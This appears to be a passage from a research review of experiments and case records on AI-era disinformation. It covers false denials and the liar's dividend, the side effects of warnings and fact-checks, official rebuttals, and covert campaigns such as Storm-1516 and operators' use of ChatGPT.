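Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI persuasion worked outside studies, its effects would be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. This is a fair challenge to forecasts of mass persuasion, but it is weaker against small covert campaigns, because outsiders can't observe private conversations and opinion polls are too noisy to detect a shift of a fraction of a point. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, claims more cautiously that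 real-world influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

These results make it unlikely that persuasion alone could drive a spiral. Link 1 can still operate through talk or doubt, but none of these experiments measured either across a population.

### False denials of written reports

An official who lies about genuine evidence has an easier task than a foreign forger, because the public already listens to him. Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022 to test whether such lies help politicians. Each participant read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a response, written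 by the researchers, that falsely called the story misinformation. One version of the response stressed how hard it is to know what is true (informational uncertainty), and another blamed the politician's opponents (oppositional rallying).

Both versions of the false denial raised support for the politician when used against written reports, the appeal to uncertainty by 0.17 standard deviations on average and the attack on opponents by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and a gain of 0.2 would move someone from the middle to above about 58 per cent of people. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a false denial.

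The evidence that people believed the denials is less clear. In the last experiment, 44 per cent of participants who saw no response thought the politician had made the remark, compared with 36 per cent of those who saw the appeal to uncertainty and 35 per cent of those who saw the attack on opponents. Three earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no significant change in belief. Some people may have rewarded the politician for fighting back without believing that the report was false.

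Schiff and colleagues expected appeals to uncertainty to work best on independents, and rallying supporters against opponents to work best on the politician's own party. Neither pattern was clear. Attacking opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party, but also by 0.17 among supporters of the other party. Independents responded no more to the appeal to uncertainty than the politician's own party did. The results therefore don't show whether false denials work only when the public no longer knows what to believe, as link 4 requires.

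The comparison with a flat denial raises another problem for link 4. In the third experiment, participants saw an apology, a flat denial or a claim that the story was misinformation. The misinformation claim earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the flat denial, a difference that could easily be chance. Politicians who falsely claim misinformation may therefore gain about as much support as liars did before anyone worried about deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues point out that today's distrust may instead have made flat denials more effective too. Choosing between these explanations would require an experiment that first lowered the trust of randomly chosen participants and then showed everyone the same lie.

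### False denials of video

Denials were less effective against video. Schiff and colleagues tested each kind of denial against video twice, and support did not rise significantly in three of the four tests. The exception came in November 2022, when attacking opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The midterm elections had just taken place, so party loyalty may have been unusually strong. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen from 22 to 8 per cent between the two experiments.

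In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found a much larger effect. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring through a speech, and asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read a statement calling the clip a deepfake, and half read an apology. Participants rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 out of 7 after the false denial and 3.0 after the apology. Those who read the denial were also more inclined to think the clip was fake.

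The choice of comparison explains some of the disagreement. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, whereas silence leaves the matter open, so part of the gap probably reflects the damage done by confessing. Grohmann and colleagues' analysis fits this reading, since a stronger belief that the video was fake accounted for only about 0.20 of the 1.22 points separating the groups. Successful deception therefore does not explain most of the benefit, though the estimate is uncertain because the researchers could not assign beliefs at random.

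But confessing doesn't always hurt a politician so much. In the American experiments with written reports, lying had a smaller advantage over apologizing than it typically had over staying silent. The type of scandal may explain this, because an apology for an offensive remark can show decency, while an apology for being drunk at work mainly confirms a failure to do the job. The experiments also used different measures. Grohmann and colleagues asked how capable a leader the politician was, while Schiff and colleagues asked whether people would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

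Familiarity is another plausible cause. Grohmann and colleagues note that participants found half of the American videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have encountered before. Their German participants were mostly students, and the average age was 30. They knew neither the clips nor the politicians, and had no party loyalty or vote at stake. They were well suited to showing how strangers judge an unfamiliar clip, but not how an official's own voters would react to a recording of him.

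The American data also predate the spread of easy AI image and video tools, and the German data are from early 2024, when AI video was much less convincing than it is now. Confidence in video already seems to have been weak by then. Participants who read an apology from Dade Phelan, the speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, still rated his clip at 4.09 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant "undecided" about whether someone had manipulated it. His supposed admission had not convinced them that the footage was genuine. His halting speech may simply have made the clip look edited, though, since participants were less suspicious of the other politician's clip. Better fakes have probably made false denials of video more believable since 2024, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

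### Denials and trust in the media

There is only weak evidence that false denials make later lies more believable by reducing trust in the media. In the four experiments where Schiff and colleagues compared a denial with silence, neither kind of denial significantly changed trust in the media. Trust had little room to fall, however, because only 23 to 33 per cent of participants who saw no denial said they trusted the media.

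In the experiment that used an apology as the comparison, trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the claim of misinformation and 0.09 lower after a flat denial. Schiff and colleagues suspect that the apology raised trust, because a politician who confesses confirms that reporters were right. If so, a false denial prevents that increase but does not reduce trust below its starting level.

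Grohmann and colleagues found no significant difference in media trust between the deepfake claim and the apology. But with 182 people, their experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.42 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed an effect as small as the American one. People who thought the genuine video was fake tended to trust the media less, though the correlation was modest (−0.20). Mistaking real footage for a deepfake might lower trust, or people who already distrust the media might be quicker to see a deepfake. Link 4 predicts the second, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right because it measured both trust and belief about the video after the denial.

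### Readers who turn to a trusted newspaper

Lower trust could also help slow the loop if it leads people to better sources. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers, nearly all subscribers, took one of two quizzes. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which were AI-generated. The other used similar pictures, all real, and asked which countries they were taken in. Readers got 28 per cent of the AI questions right, compared with 88 per cent of the geography questions.

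Readers who took the AI quiz became more worried about disinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. They also trusted every outlet in the survey slightly less, from TikTok to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. Trust fell by around 0.05 standard deviations for each outlet, or about 0.1 on an index combining them, which is the figure in the working paper of the same title. Trust in the newspaper fell by only about 0.02 points, from an average of 2.9 out of 3.

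Yet these readers used the newspaper more. Campante and colleagues tracked about 6,000 of them on its website, and those who took the AI quiz made 2.5 per cent more visits over the next three days than those who took the other one. The difference shrank over the following weeks and was no longer statistically clear after the first five days. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, the share of readers still subscribed was about one percentage point higher in the AI quiz group, which amounts to roughly a third fewer cancellations.

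Their explanation is that people choose news partly by comparing how reliable the available sources are. Suppose a good newspaper has an error score of 2 and a typical social media feed has a score of 4. AI fakes add 2 to the feed's score but only 0.5 to the newspaper's, because its reporters check pictures. The newspaper becomes less reliable, with a score of 2.5, but its lead over the feed grows from 2 to 3.5. A reader can therefore reasonably trust the newspaper less while having more reason to read it.

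This is the best experimental evidence so far for a balancing loop. If fakes push people towards outlets that catch fakes, the next campaign should reach a better-protected audience. Campante and colleagues observed this shift but did not test whether the extra visits made anyone better at spotting false stories. Heavy readers made more visits after the quiz but light readers didn't change their habits, so the people who most needed a reliable source may have been the least likely to turn to one.

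The setting was also favourable. These readers trusted the newspaper almost completely, and the newspaper itself gave them the quiz, so the warning came from a source they could turn to for reliable news. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) reports that learning about generative AI makes news less believable, and someone with no trusted outlet might respond by reading less news of any kind. The balancing effect also depends on readers being able to reach the real newspaper. A government can cut off that access by blocking it, and an operator who clones its website, as Doppelganger did with other newspapers, can exploit readers' loyalty.

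It isn't clear how long readers remember the lesson. A survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect of the quiz on worry or trust. The small loss of trust might have faded, or the original result might not hold for other readers. A larger trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), divided about 150,000 subscribers into three groups in autumn 2025. One received an article and quiz on spotting AI video, one a different article, and one nothing. The registry entry gives no results, but the group that received nothing should help to separate the effect of the AI lesson from the effect of hearing from the newspaper.

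### Repeated lies and official liars

Each participant in the liar's dividend experiments judged a politician after a single false denial, usually within minutes. Real officials make repeated denials, and the public sometimes learns which were false. By the Bayesian argument, a liar's credibility should then decline, and Grohmann and colleagues likewise raise the possibility of a turning point after which lying hurts the liar more than it helps. An experiment with one lie can't detect that point, or a slow loss of media trust that becomes measurable only after many accusations of fakery.

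These experiments also did not test a denial by a state. The liars were individual politicians, mostly out of office and unknown to the German participants, with no power over the reporters who had exposed them. A ministry can repeat its denial through public broadcasters, order platforms to remove the footage and prosecute the person who filmed it. That might make the lie more effective by hiding contrary evidence. In one of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, a fact-check removed the politician's small gain, but a state that controls the media could prevent anyone from publishing a fact-check. Censorship might also make people more suspicious, especially if they had already seen the video. In wartime, people may accept an official denial for reasons that have little to do with whether they believe it.

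## Experiments on warnings, corrections and official rebuttals

Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news reports about misinformation can all reduce belief in false claims, but they often reduce belief in true ones too. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues ran the same experiment in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong between August and October 2022, with 6,127 participants (*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, 2024). Each participant in the six treatment groups saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. Everyone then rated three true and two false claims on a scale from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"), and said how much they trusted seven institutions, including journalists, scientists, fact-checkers and the government.

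Three groups each saw one standard intervention: a fact-check that emphasised who had made the false claim, tips on spotting fake news, or a news item about misinformation that did not say how common it is. Three other groups each saw a version that Hoes and colleagues had redesigned to create less doubt: a fact-check that focused on the claim itself, tips on spotting biased news, or a news item that also said misinformation is not widespread. The table shows how many points each version moved the ratings compared with a control group. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

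| What people saw | False claims, US | True claims, US | False claims, Poland | True claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check emphasising the source | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check emphasising the claim | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips on fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips on biased news | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| News item without context | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
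| News item with context | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

The redesign did not solve the problem, and in almost every case Hoes and colleagues found no significant difference between the standard and redesigned versions. Chance probably explains why the table seems to show one kind of fact-check damaging belief in true claims only in America and the other only in Poland. The versions differed subtly, and more than a third of participants failed a question checking whether they had taken in what they saw. In Hong Kong nothing had a significant effect, though the changes were in similar directions. Only 9 per cent of that sample was 55 or older, compared with about a third elsewhere, and Hoes and colleagues suggest that younger people may already have known more about misinformation.

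People doubted particular true statements more, but most of the interventions left their trust in journalists, scientists and the government unchanged in all three countries. These results support link 3 for trust in information but not for trust in the people who supply it. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, this doubt and all the other effects, useful and harmful, had disappeared.

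### Why better discernment can mean more mistakes

Whether a fact-check or warning helps depends on how many false items people see. Suppose a reader believes 70 per cent of true items and 40 per cent of false ones. If a fact-check lowers these figures to 66 and 26 per cent, discernment, the gap between them, rises from 30 points to 40. A warning that lowered them to 60 and 36 per cent would reduce discernment to 24 points.

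The fact-check looks like the better of the two, but it can make a reader wrong more often even as it makes them better at telling true from false, because false items are rare in real news diets. *Striking the balance between fake and real* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) cites estimates that they make up less than 1 per cent of the information people encounter. If 10 of 1,000 items are false, the reader wrongly rejects about 40 more true items and wrongly accepts only one or two fewer false ones. If half the items were false, the reader would wrongly reject 20 more true items but wrongly accept 70 fewer false ones, making 50 fewer mistakes overall.

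An intervention reduces the number of mistakes only if the share of false items is above a/(a + b), where a is the fall in belief in true items and b is the fall in belief in false ones. In the example, this threshold is 4/18, or 22 per cent. The American results from Hoes and colleagues give rough thresholds of 23 per cent for the fact-check emphasising the source and 33 per cent for the news item with context.

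Some mistakes do more harm than others. Someone who believes a forged notice that a polling station has moved may miss the chance to vote, while doubting a true football result does no harm. When 1 per cent of items are false, the fact-check in the example is worthwhile if believing a false item does at least 28 times as much harm as doubting a true one. The share of false items also varies by place and from week to week. People see a correction attached to a false story while they are looking at that story, but they may apply a general warning to everything they read that day.

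### General warnings and specific fact-checks

Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023) compared warnings about misinformation with fact-checks in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* In January 2022, 1,305 Americans read a text and then rated the credibility of four true headlines from 0 to 100. Some read only a false article, which either denied that humans cause climate change or claimed that a corrupt elite controls the media. They gave the headlines lower ratings than people who had read about the restoration of a painting. So did people who had read a warning that misinformation is everywhere. Among those who read a false article followed by a fact-check, ratings did not differ significantly from those of the painting group.

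The warning did the same kind of damage as the falsehoods. Van der Meer and colleagues start from the theory that people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. A warning gives them a reason to be suspicious, while a fact-check may make the threat seem less prominent. The false articles did harm mainly in the climate version, where the headlines contradicted what people had just read, so some participants may have believed the article. Believing the article can't explain the warning's effect, because the warning made no false claim about the climate. However, participants rated only true headlines, so the experiment does not show whether the warning would have helped them reject false ones.

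Hameleers and van der Meer then tested whether a more balanced message would avoid the damage. Some of their 1,105 American participants read ordinary tips on spotting fake news, while others read tips on recognising reliable news, which added that most regular news can be trusted. Each kind had a general version and a version about the war in Ukraine. Participants then judged eight true and eight false headlines. None of the messages significantly changed belief in the true or the false headlines. Because the ordinary tips did no detectable harm, the experiment could not show whether balanced tips would prevent it.

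In unplanned follow-up analyses, Hameleers and van der Meer accounted for how much each participant trusted the media. For a person with a media trust score of zero, the general warning now appeared to lower belief in true headlines, and the Ukraine warning appeared to lower belief in false ones. The average trust score, however, was 3.6. According to their coefficients, the general warning lowered belief in true headlines by about 1 point, on a scale from −8 to 8, for someone with a trust score of 1. At the average score it lowered belief by less than 0.2 points, and among the most trusting people it raised belief. If this pattern is real, warnings do the most harm to people who already distrust the media, which would help to sustain a loop, but the pattern needs a planned test before it can count as evidence of a loop.

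### Warnings about deepfakes

Chesney and Citron's argument about the liar's dividend starts with warnings that make people doubt real video. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments from 2020 that tested whether warnings have this effect. Half of the participants saw a political video under a warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

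In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before using conventional medicine. Some saw the real recording and others saw a deepfake of it. The warning raised people's belief that they were watching a deepfake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale when the video was fake, and by 0.73 points when it was real. The difference between these effects could be due to chance, and there is no sign that the warning helped people spot fakes.

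The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to an abortion, an unusual position in his party. Ternovski and colleagues analysed responses from 1,925 people who knew that he was a Republican. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24 to 35 per cent. It also reduced the share who said that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion by 14 percentage points, although it was only about the technology in general and nobody had told them that the clip was fake.

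These effects are probably close to the largest that such a warning can have, because it appeared directly above the clip and people answered questions soon afterwards. Ternovski and colleagues did not measure how quickly the doubt faded. Political deepfakes were also uncommon in 2020. People have since seen many more of them and heard many more warnings, so another warning may now have less effect. Doubt about a video also does not automatically benefit a politician who lies about it. Schiff and colleagues found that falsely denying a video hardly helped politicians in 2021 and 2022, when Americans had already heard such warnings.

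Other ways of teaching people about deepfakes may do less harm. Nieman Lab, which covers research on journalism, described a test with 5,750 Americans in which short, specific lessons about deepfakes sometimes reduced the videos' effects, but only slightly. Broad knowledge of politics and digital technology did most to help people tell real videos from fake ones, but a government can't teach that in a short warning before an election.

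### Alarm and support for restrictions

Warnings could also drive the loop by making the public want a heavier state response, which is one form of link 4. Van der Meer and colleagues cite an experiment on this that the political scientists Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch ran with 1,790 Americans in May 2022. One group read an alarmist article about disinformation, another read a balanced article that described the same research but added evidence that disinformation has limited reach and influence, and a third read nothing.

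On seven-point scales, the alarmist article raised concern about disinformation by 0.17 points, lowered satisfaction with American democracy by 0.19 and raised support for restricting online speech by 0.19. The last two effects were only just statistically significant. The article did not measurably change people's willingness to accept election results, their support for open debate or their support for democracy as a system. Most participants already considered disinformation a serious problem, so their concern had little room to rise.

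The balanced article reduced concern much more, by 0.81 points, but it did not raise satisfaction with democracy or reduce support for restrictions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that alarm may raise demand for protection more readily than reassurance lowers it. If so, a government that alternates between the two could steadily increase support for restrictions, though no one has tested this over repeated rounds. The effect on satisfaction is disputed. Messages about online misinformation also lowered it in an American experiment in 2022, but preliminary results from another comparison of alarmist, balanced and reassuring messages show no effect.

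### The case for corrections

Defenders of corrections can accept these findings and still argue that corrections work as intended. In Hoes and colleagues' American results, both kinds of fact-check improved discernment, and the one emphasising the source reduced belief in false claims more than three times as much as belief in true ones. Hameleers and van der Meer also cite earlier experiments, and a meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues, in which fact-checks reduced false beliefs. The discernment example above isn't a strong objection to a fact-check that people read because they have just seen the false story. A more practical difficulty is that the people most inclined to believe a falsehood are less likely to choose to read its correction.

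The evidence is weaker for prebunking, which means teaching people a manipulation trick before they meet it. Roozenbeek and van der Linden designed a game that exposes players to a small dose of misinformation so that they learn to recognise it. According to Hameleers and van der Meer, such games make false headlines less credible, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed existing experiments and found no improvement in discernment. Guess and colleagues found that short media literacy tips did improve discernment in the United States and India. Van der Meer and colleagues point out that those tips can also make mainstream headlines seem less accurate. When this happened, discernment rose because belief in false headlines fell more than belief in mainstream ones.

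Defenders also argue that careful wording can prevent the side effects. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, the balanced article reduced fear without lowering satisfaction with democracy, which supports this argument. But in the experiment by Hoes and colleagues, the news item with context still reduced belief in true claims. These results are compatible, since people can become less afraid of disinformation and still read the next headline with more suspicion. Van der Meer and colleagues had a more hopeful result with a message that put the threat in proportion. People who read it found true headlines more credible than people who read the warning did, though no more credible than the painting group did. *Combating Disinformation with News Literacy Interventions* notes that few researchers have examined how the content of news literacy messages changes their effects.

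Because these effects fade quickly, a single clumsy warning probably won't damage trust for long, and a single good fact-check won't protect people for long. Fact-checkers who want a lasting benefit have to keep publishing, and each new item may renew some of the doubt. The experiments exposed people to only one or two messages, so they can't show whether repeated exposure makes the doubt permanent or makes people stop noticing the messages.

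### When the government is the speaker

These experiments show how corrections and warnings from journalists, fact-checkers and literacy campaigns affect people's beliefs, but not what happens when a ministry issues the message. A government may have more evidence than a newspaper, but it is often a party to the dispute and can punish people who disagree. Most of the experimental evidence on official rebuttals comes from China, where these differences are especially large.

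*A War of (Mis)Information* (Huang, 2017) reports experiments within two surveys of Chinese internet users. Anti-government rumours lowered trust in the government, even when they came with little evidence. Official rebuttals generally made people less likely to believe the rumour but often failed to restore the lost trust. They restored it when the government offered solid and vivid evidence, or when public figures people saw as independent endorsed the rebuttal. The rumour lowered trust and the rebuttal only failed to restore it, so this is not link 3. A rebuttal with strong evidence would make the loop a balancing one, although Huang considers such rebuttals hard to produce.

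In Chen and Lu's *In Punishment We Trust* (2024), Chinese participants found official rebuttals more credible when they included details and evidence, and also when they announced that someone had been punished for the rumour. People may infer that the police would not punish someone for telling the truth, or they may be reluctant to say in a survey that they doubt the police. Either way, officials who want to be believed have a reason to add punishments to their rebuttals, so the state's response could become harsher even without a fall in trust.

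A rebuttal can also silence people without persuading them. Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Wedging and Chilling*, studied an episode of online activism in China with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. The government's rebuttals did not significantly change people's factual beliefs or political attitudes, but people shared less information, especially if they were critics of the government. Zhang and Gao attribute this to fear. They argue that once officials have set the tone, contradicting them in public becomes risky and dissidents lose their sense of solidarity. Someone who only counted posts would wrongly conclude that the rebuttals had changed people's minds.

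Official denials can persuade people even when they are false. Wang and Huang (2020), in *When “Fake News” Becomes Real*, found that Chinese citizens became less likely to believe news after the authorities denied it. The experiment used a story about car registration policy, according to Big Think, a popular science magazine. Wang and Huang also reason that a government could lose power if people discover that its denials were false. In another Chinese experiment, however, with 2,236 people, misleadingly positive claims about the economy and air pollution raised support for the government, and after a credible source corrected the claims, support was still at least as high as among people who had never seen them.

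These findings may not apply to democracies, where citizens can hear an opposition party or a free press challenge a ministry's rebuttal. That could make a false rebuttal more damaging to the government and a true one more convincing. People in a democracy also have less reason to fear sharing a story that officials have denied, so they may keep sharing it if the rebuttal doesn't persuade them.

In *Reactions to China-linked Fake News*, Bauer and Wilson showed people in Taiwan, a democracy and a frequent target of suspected Chinese disinformation, a real rumour and its rebuttal. They found at best mixed evidence that these texts polarised Taiwanese society, but consistent evidence that they turned people against China, although neither text mentioned China. People can thus direct their suspicion at a foreign rival instead of their own government. That would weaken link 3 within the country,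 but it could worsen the security dilemma between the two governments.

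## Records of covert campaigns and government counter-campaigns

Unlike experiments, in which a researcher presents the message to people, records of real campaigns show how far false stories actually spread and what governments do about them. These records bear mainly on links 1 and 2. They contain little about trust because the people who uncover campaigns rarely survey the audience before and after.

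### How investigators observe campaigns

Social media companies have the best data on fake accounts, including login records and registration details that outsiders can't get. When a company finds accounts working together under false identities, it removes them (a "takedown") and sometimes shares the data with researchers. Jackson and Hendrix mention X's takedown of a network of 200,000 accounts. The number of accounts removed doesn't measure how many people read their posts. Takedowns also don't cover a campaign's activity on other platforms, and they rarely include real people whom an operator pays to post.

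AI companies can observe an earlier stage, when operators draft posts and write reports for their bosses, but only on their own systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from February 2026, describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, OpenAI found only one account, but the reports the user uploaded described an operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts that used Chinese AI models. ChatGPT refused a request concerning Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, but weeks later the user's prompts indicated that the operation had gone ahead.

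Operators' own reports are better evidence of what they intended than of what they achieved, because staff want to impress their employers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes Russian operatives who used ChatGPT to write up their work and took credit for events they had not caused.

To work out who is behind a campaign, investigators compare clues such as posting hours, shared website code, advertising accounts and signs of advance knowledge. *Attribution Russian information influence* provides a framework for combining open, proprietary and classified evidence. Under it, investigators state how confident they are and how far the state was involved, because a government can order a campaign, pay a contractor for it or merely tolerate it.

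Outsiders can't check classified evidence, and the accuser is often a party to the conflict. Storm-1516 is the operation behind the invented story of Zelenskyy's yachts. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports a claim by Ukrainian intelligence that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid for the operation's servers and AI tools. The European Union believes that John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, supports the operation. Dougan denies any links to the Russian government and told NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news sites, that he had never heard of Storm-1516.

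Researchers can also count posts that contain particular words. This requires less access than the other methods, because commercial tools still count posts on X even where they don't supply the text. The method misses people who discuss a story in other words, and it counts people who mock the story along with those who believe it.

### Eleven invented stories about Zelenskyy

Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, used keyword counts to measure how much Storm-1516 changed what people talked about. Between July 2023 and December 2024, the operation released at least 65 known stories, of which 21 targeted Zelenskyy or his wife, Olena Zelenska. Eleven of those 21 were about luxury purchases and named brands such as Bugatti and Cartier. Almost nobody had mentioned these brands together with Zelenskyy before, so a burst of posts containing both names very probably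 came from the invented story.

For each story, they compared the weeks after its release with the four weeks before:

share(i, j) = a(i) + B(j) + error

Here a(i) is story i's average share before its release, and B(j) is the average increase j weeks afterwards, with week 0 starting on the day of release. The table gives the increases in percentage points. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

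| Week | Posts about Zelenskyy with the story's keywords | Posts about Zelenskyy implying corruption | Searches about Zelenskyy with the story's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before release | under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Week 0 | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| Week 1 | +0.9 | – | +2.5 |
| Week 2 | – | – | +0.8 |
| Weeks 3 and 4 | – | – | – |

People on X posted about Zelenskyy about 75,000 times a day, so 8 per cent would be about 40,000 posts in an average week. Accusations of corruption rose from about 10 to 17 per cent of posts, which suggests that the stories added to the accusations of corruption and didn't just displace other accusations. On average over the full 18 months, the 11 releases made the share of posts alleging corruption about a tenth higher than it would otherwise have been.

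The corruption figures are less reliable than the keyword counts. An AI model classified a sample of 40,000 posts. In a check against human judges, it found only 58 per cent of the posts that implied corruption, although 87 per cent of the posts it flagged did imply it. The true share of such posts before a release was therefore probably nearer 15 per cent than 10. Timing is a bigger problem. If the operators released stories when American politicians were already arguing about aid to Ukraine, some of the extra talk of corruption would have happened anyway, though the aid debate can't explain the sudden rise in mentions of Cartier.

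Fake accounts could also have inflated the counts. NewsGuard lists bots among the operation's tools, but Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, examined 77 Storm-1516 stories and found that paid influencers did most of the spreading. When Warren and colleagues left out the fifth of users with the fewest followers, who are the most likely to be bots, the effects were as large or larger. The rise in Google searches also suggests real people were paying attention.

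Warren and colleagues estimate that, if the operation's other stories did equally well, it shaped 7 to 10 per cent of talk about its chosen topics throughout the period. This is a large assumption, because the 11 stories made up only 17 per cent of the operation's known output, and a story about a president's supposed Bugatti is probably easier to gossip about than most invented stories.

### Talk and belief

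A story can make up 8 per cent of discussion without changing anyone's mind. Someone who posts ten times is counted ten times. Someone who already thought Zelenskyy was corrupt may just gain another example, and someone who searches for the story may be checking whether it is true. Support for Ukraine fell among Republican-leaning Americans over about two years, but not among Democrats. Warren and colleagues don't attribute this decline to Storm-1516, and party leaders are an obvious alternative cause.

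They reply that belief may be the wrong thing to measure. Earlier studies compared people who saw Russian posts with similar people who didn't, and found no effect on attitudes or votes. If a story spreads because other people retell it, the comparison group hears it too, so these studies can miss part of the effect. Politicians may also react to a story because people are discussing it, even if they don't believe it. Research on Twitter found that American legislators tend to follow the topics their supporters discuss. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, linked to the yacht story while arguing against money for Ukraine.

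This is good evidence for link 1 in the form of talk, but it doesn't show a state responding to disinformation, because Greene repeated the story rather than countering it. The talk also faded quickly, with a story's share of posts falling to about an eighth of its first-week level by the week after release. The operation kept people talking about the subject by releasing new stories, which in the simple model of the loop is fresh input (s) rather than a gain above 1.

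Meduza reports that in the first quarter of 2026 Storm-1516 produced fake stories at twice the rate of a year earlier. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research group, reported in September 2026 that the operation was targeting the Baltic states. We can't tell from the increase whether exposing the operation provoked the operators or whether AI made the stories cheaper to produce.

### What AI added

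Linvill and Warren (2023) point out in *Infektion's Evolution* that, even before AI, the internet had made narrative laundering faster and cheaper than in Soviet times. Wack and colleagues could date DC Weekly's adoption of AI because the operators left parts of their instructions in published articles. One article from the first day of AI use carried a notice that it had been generated with OpenAI's GPT-3. The operators also used AI to choose material. In one leaked note, the model gave a Fox News article about alleged abuses by the US tax authority a score of 75, partly because the story could affect public trust in government agencies.

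After DC Weekly began using AI, it also published more articles about guns and crime, even when the researchers accounted for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. In their survey experiment, 880 Americans read articles about the Ukraine war published before or after the site adopted AI. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. The BBC and Clemson researchers exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, and several almost identical sites appeared within months.

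AI can also help an operator place articles in publications that already have readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes an Iranian network that invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish their articles. According to Radio Farda, a US-funded Persian-language broadcaster, the network placed almost 100 articles in 12 online outlets. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. Linvill told NPR that a few years earlier, an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to write so convincingly.

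These placements don't show that people read the articles, however, and some were easy to get. One author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) notes that the network published more after the war between the United States and Iran began in 2026. OpenAI thought the network behaved like a commercial firm working for hire but could not identify the client, so the case is weak evidence about what the Iranian state was doing.

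The Russian operation in the same report came closer to provoking a state response. Its operatives said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one school had held such an event. After a Polish news site reported it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found. However, one politician's suggestion is far from a ban, and the operatives had exploited a decades-old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians.

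In its first report on influence operations, published in 2024, OpenAI rated none of them above category 2 on the six-level "breakout scale", The Decoder reported. Investigators use this scale to judge how far an operation has spread beyond its first audience. The highest category includes operations that trigger a policy response, so a government can raise an operation's score by reacting to it.

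### Governments that answer with covert campaigns

The clearest record of one state's propaganda provoking another's comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) reported that the US military had used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to disparage Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, the first available in the Philippines. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X. The campaign was "payback" for Beijing's efforts to blame Washington for the pandemic, and was also meant to counter China's influence in the Philippines. One officer told Reuters that the aim was to "drag China through the mud". The Defense Department overrode strong objections from senior American diplomats in the region.

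This fits the security dilemma that Farrell and Schneier describe, except that much of the harm fell on a third country. Reuters established what the military did but did not measure how many Filipinos refused a vaccine because of it. Confidence in vaccines had already fallen sharply in the Philippines after a 2017 scare over a dengue vaccine. Any doubt the posts caused at the time would also belong to link 1. Link 3 would be a loss of trust in American or health authorities after people learned who wrote the posts, which most could not have known before 2024.

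Exposure has changed how the Pentagon runs its covert online campaigns but has not ended them. In August 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and the research company Graphika analysed well over 100 pro-Western accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. The accounts used AI-generated profile photos and front media outlets to promote familiar American positions on the Middle East and Central Asia, and had almost no audience. A month later the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had ordered a review of its covert online work. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) recalls the concern that such methods could damage American credibility even when the information was true.

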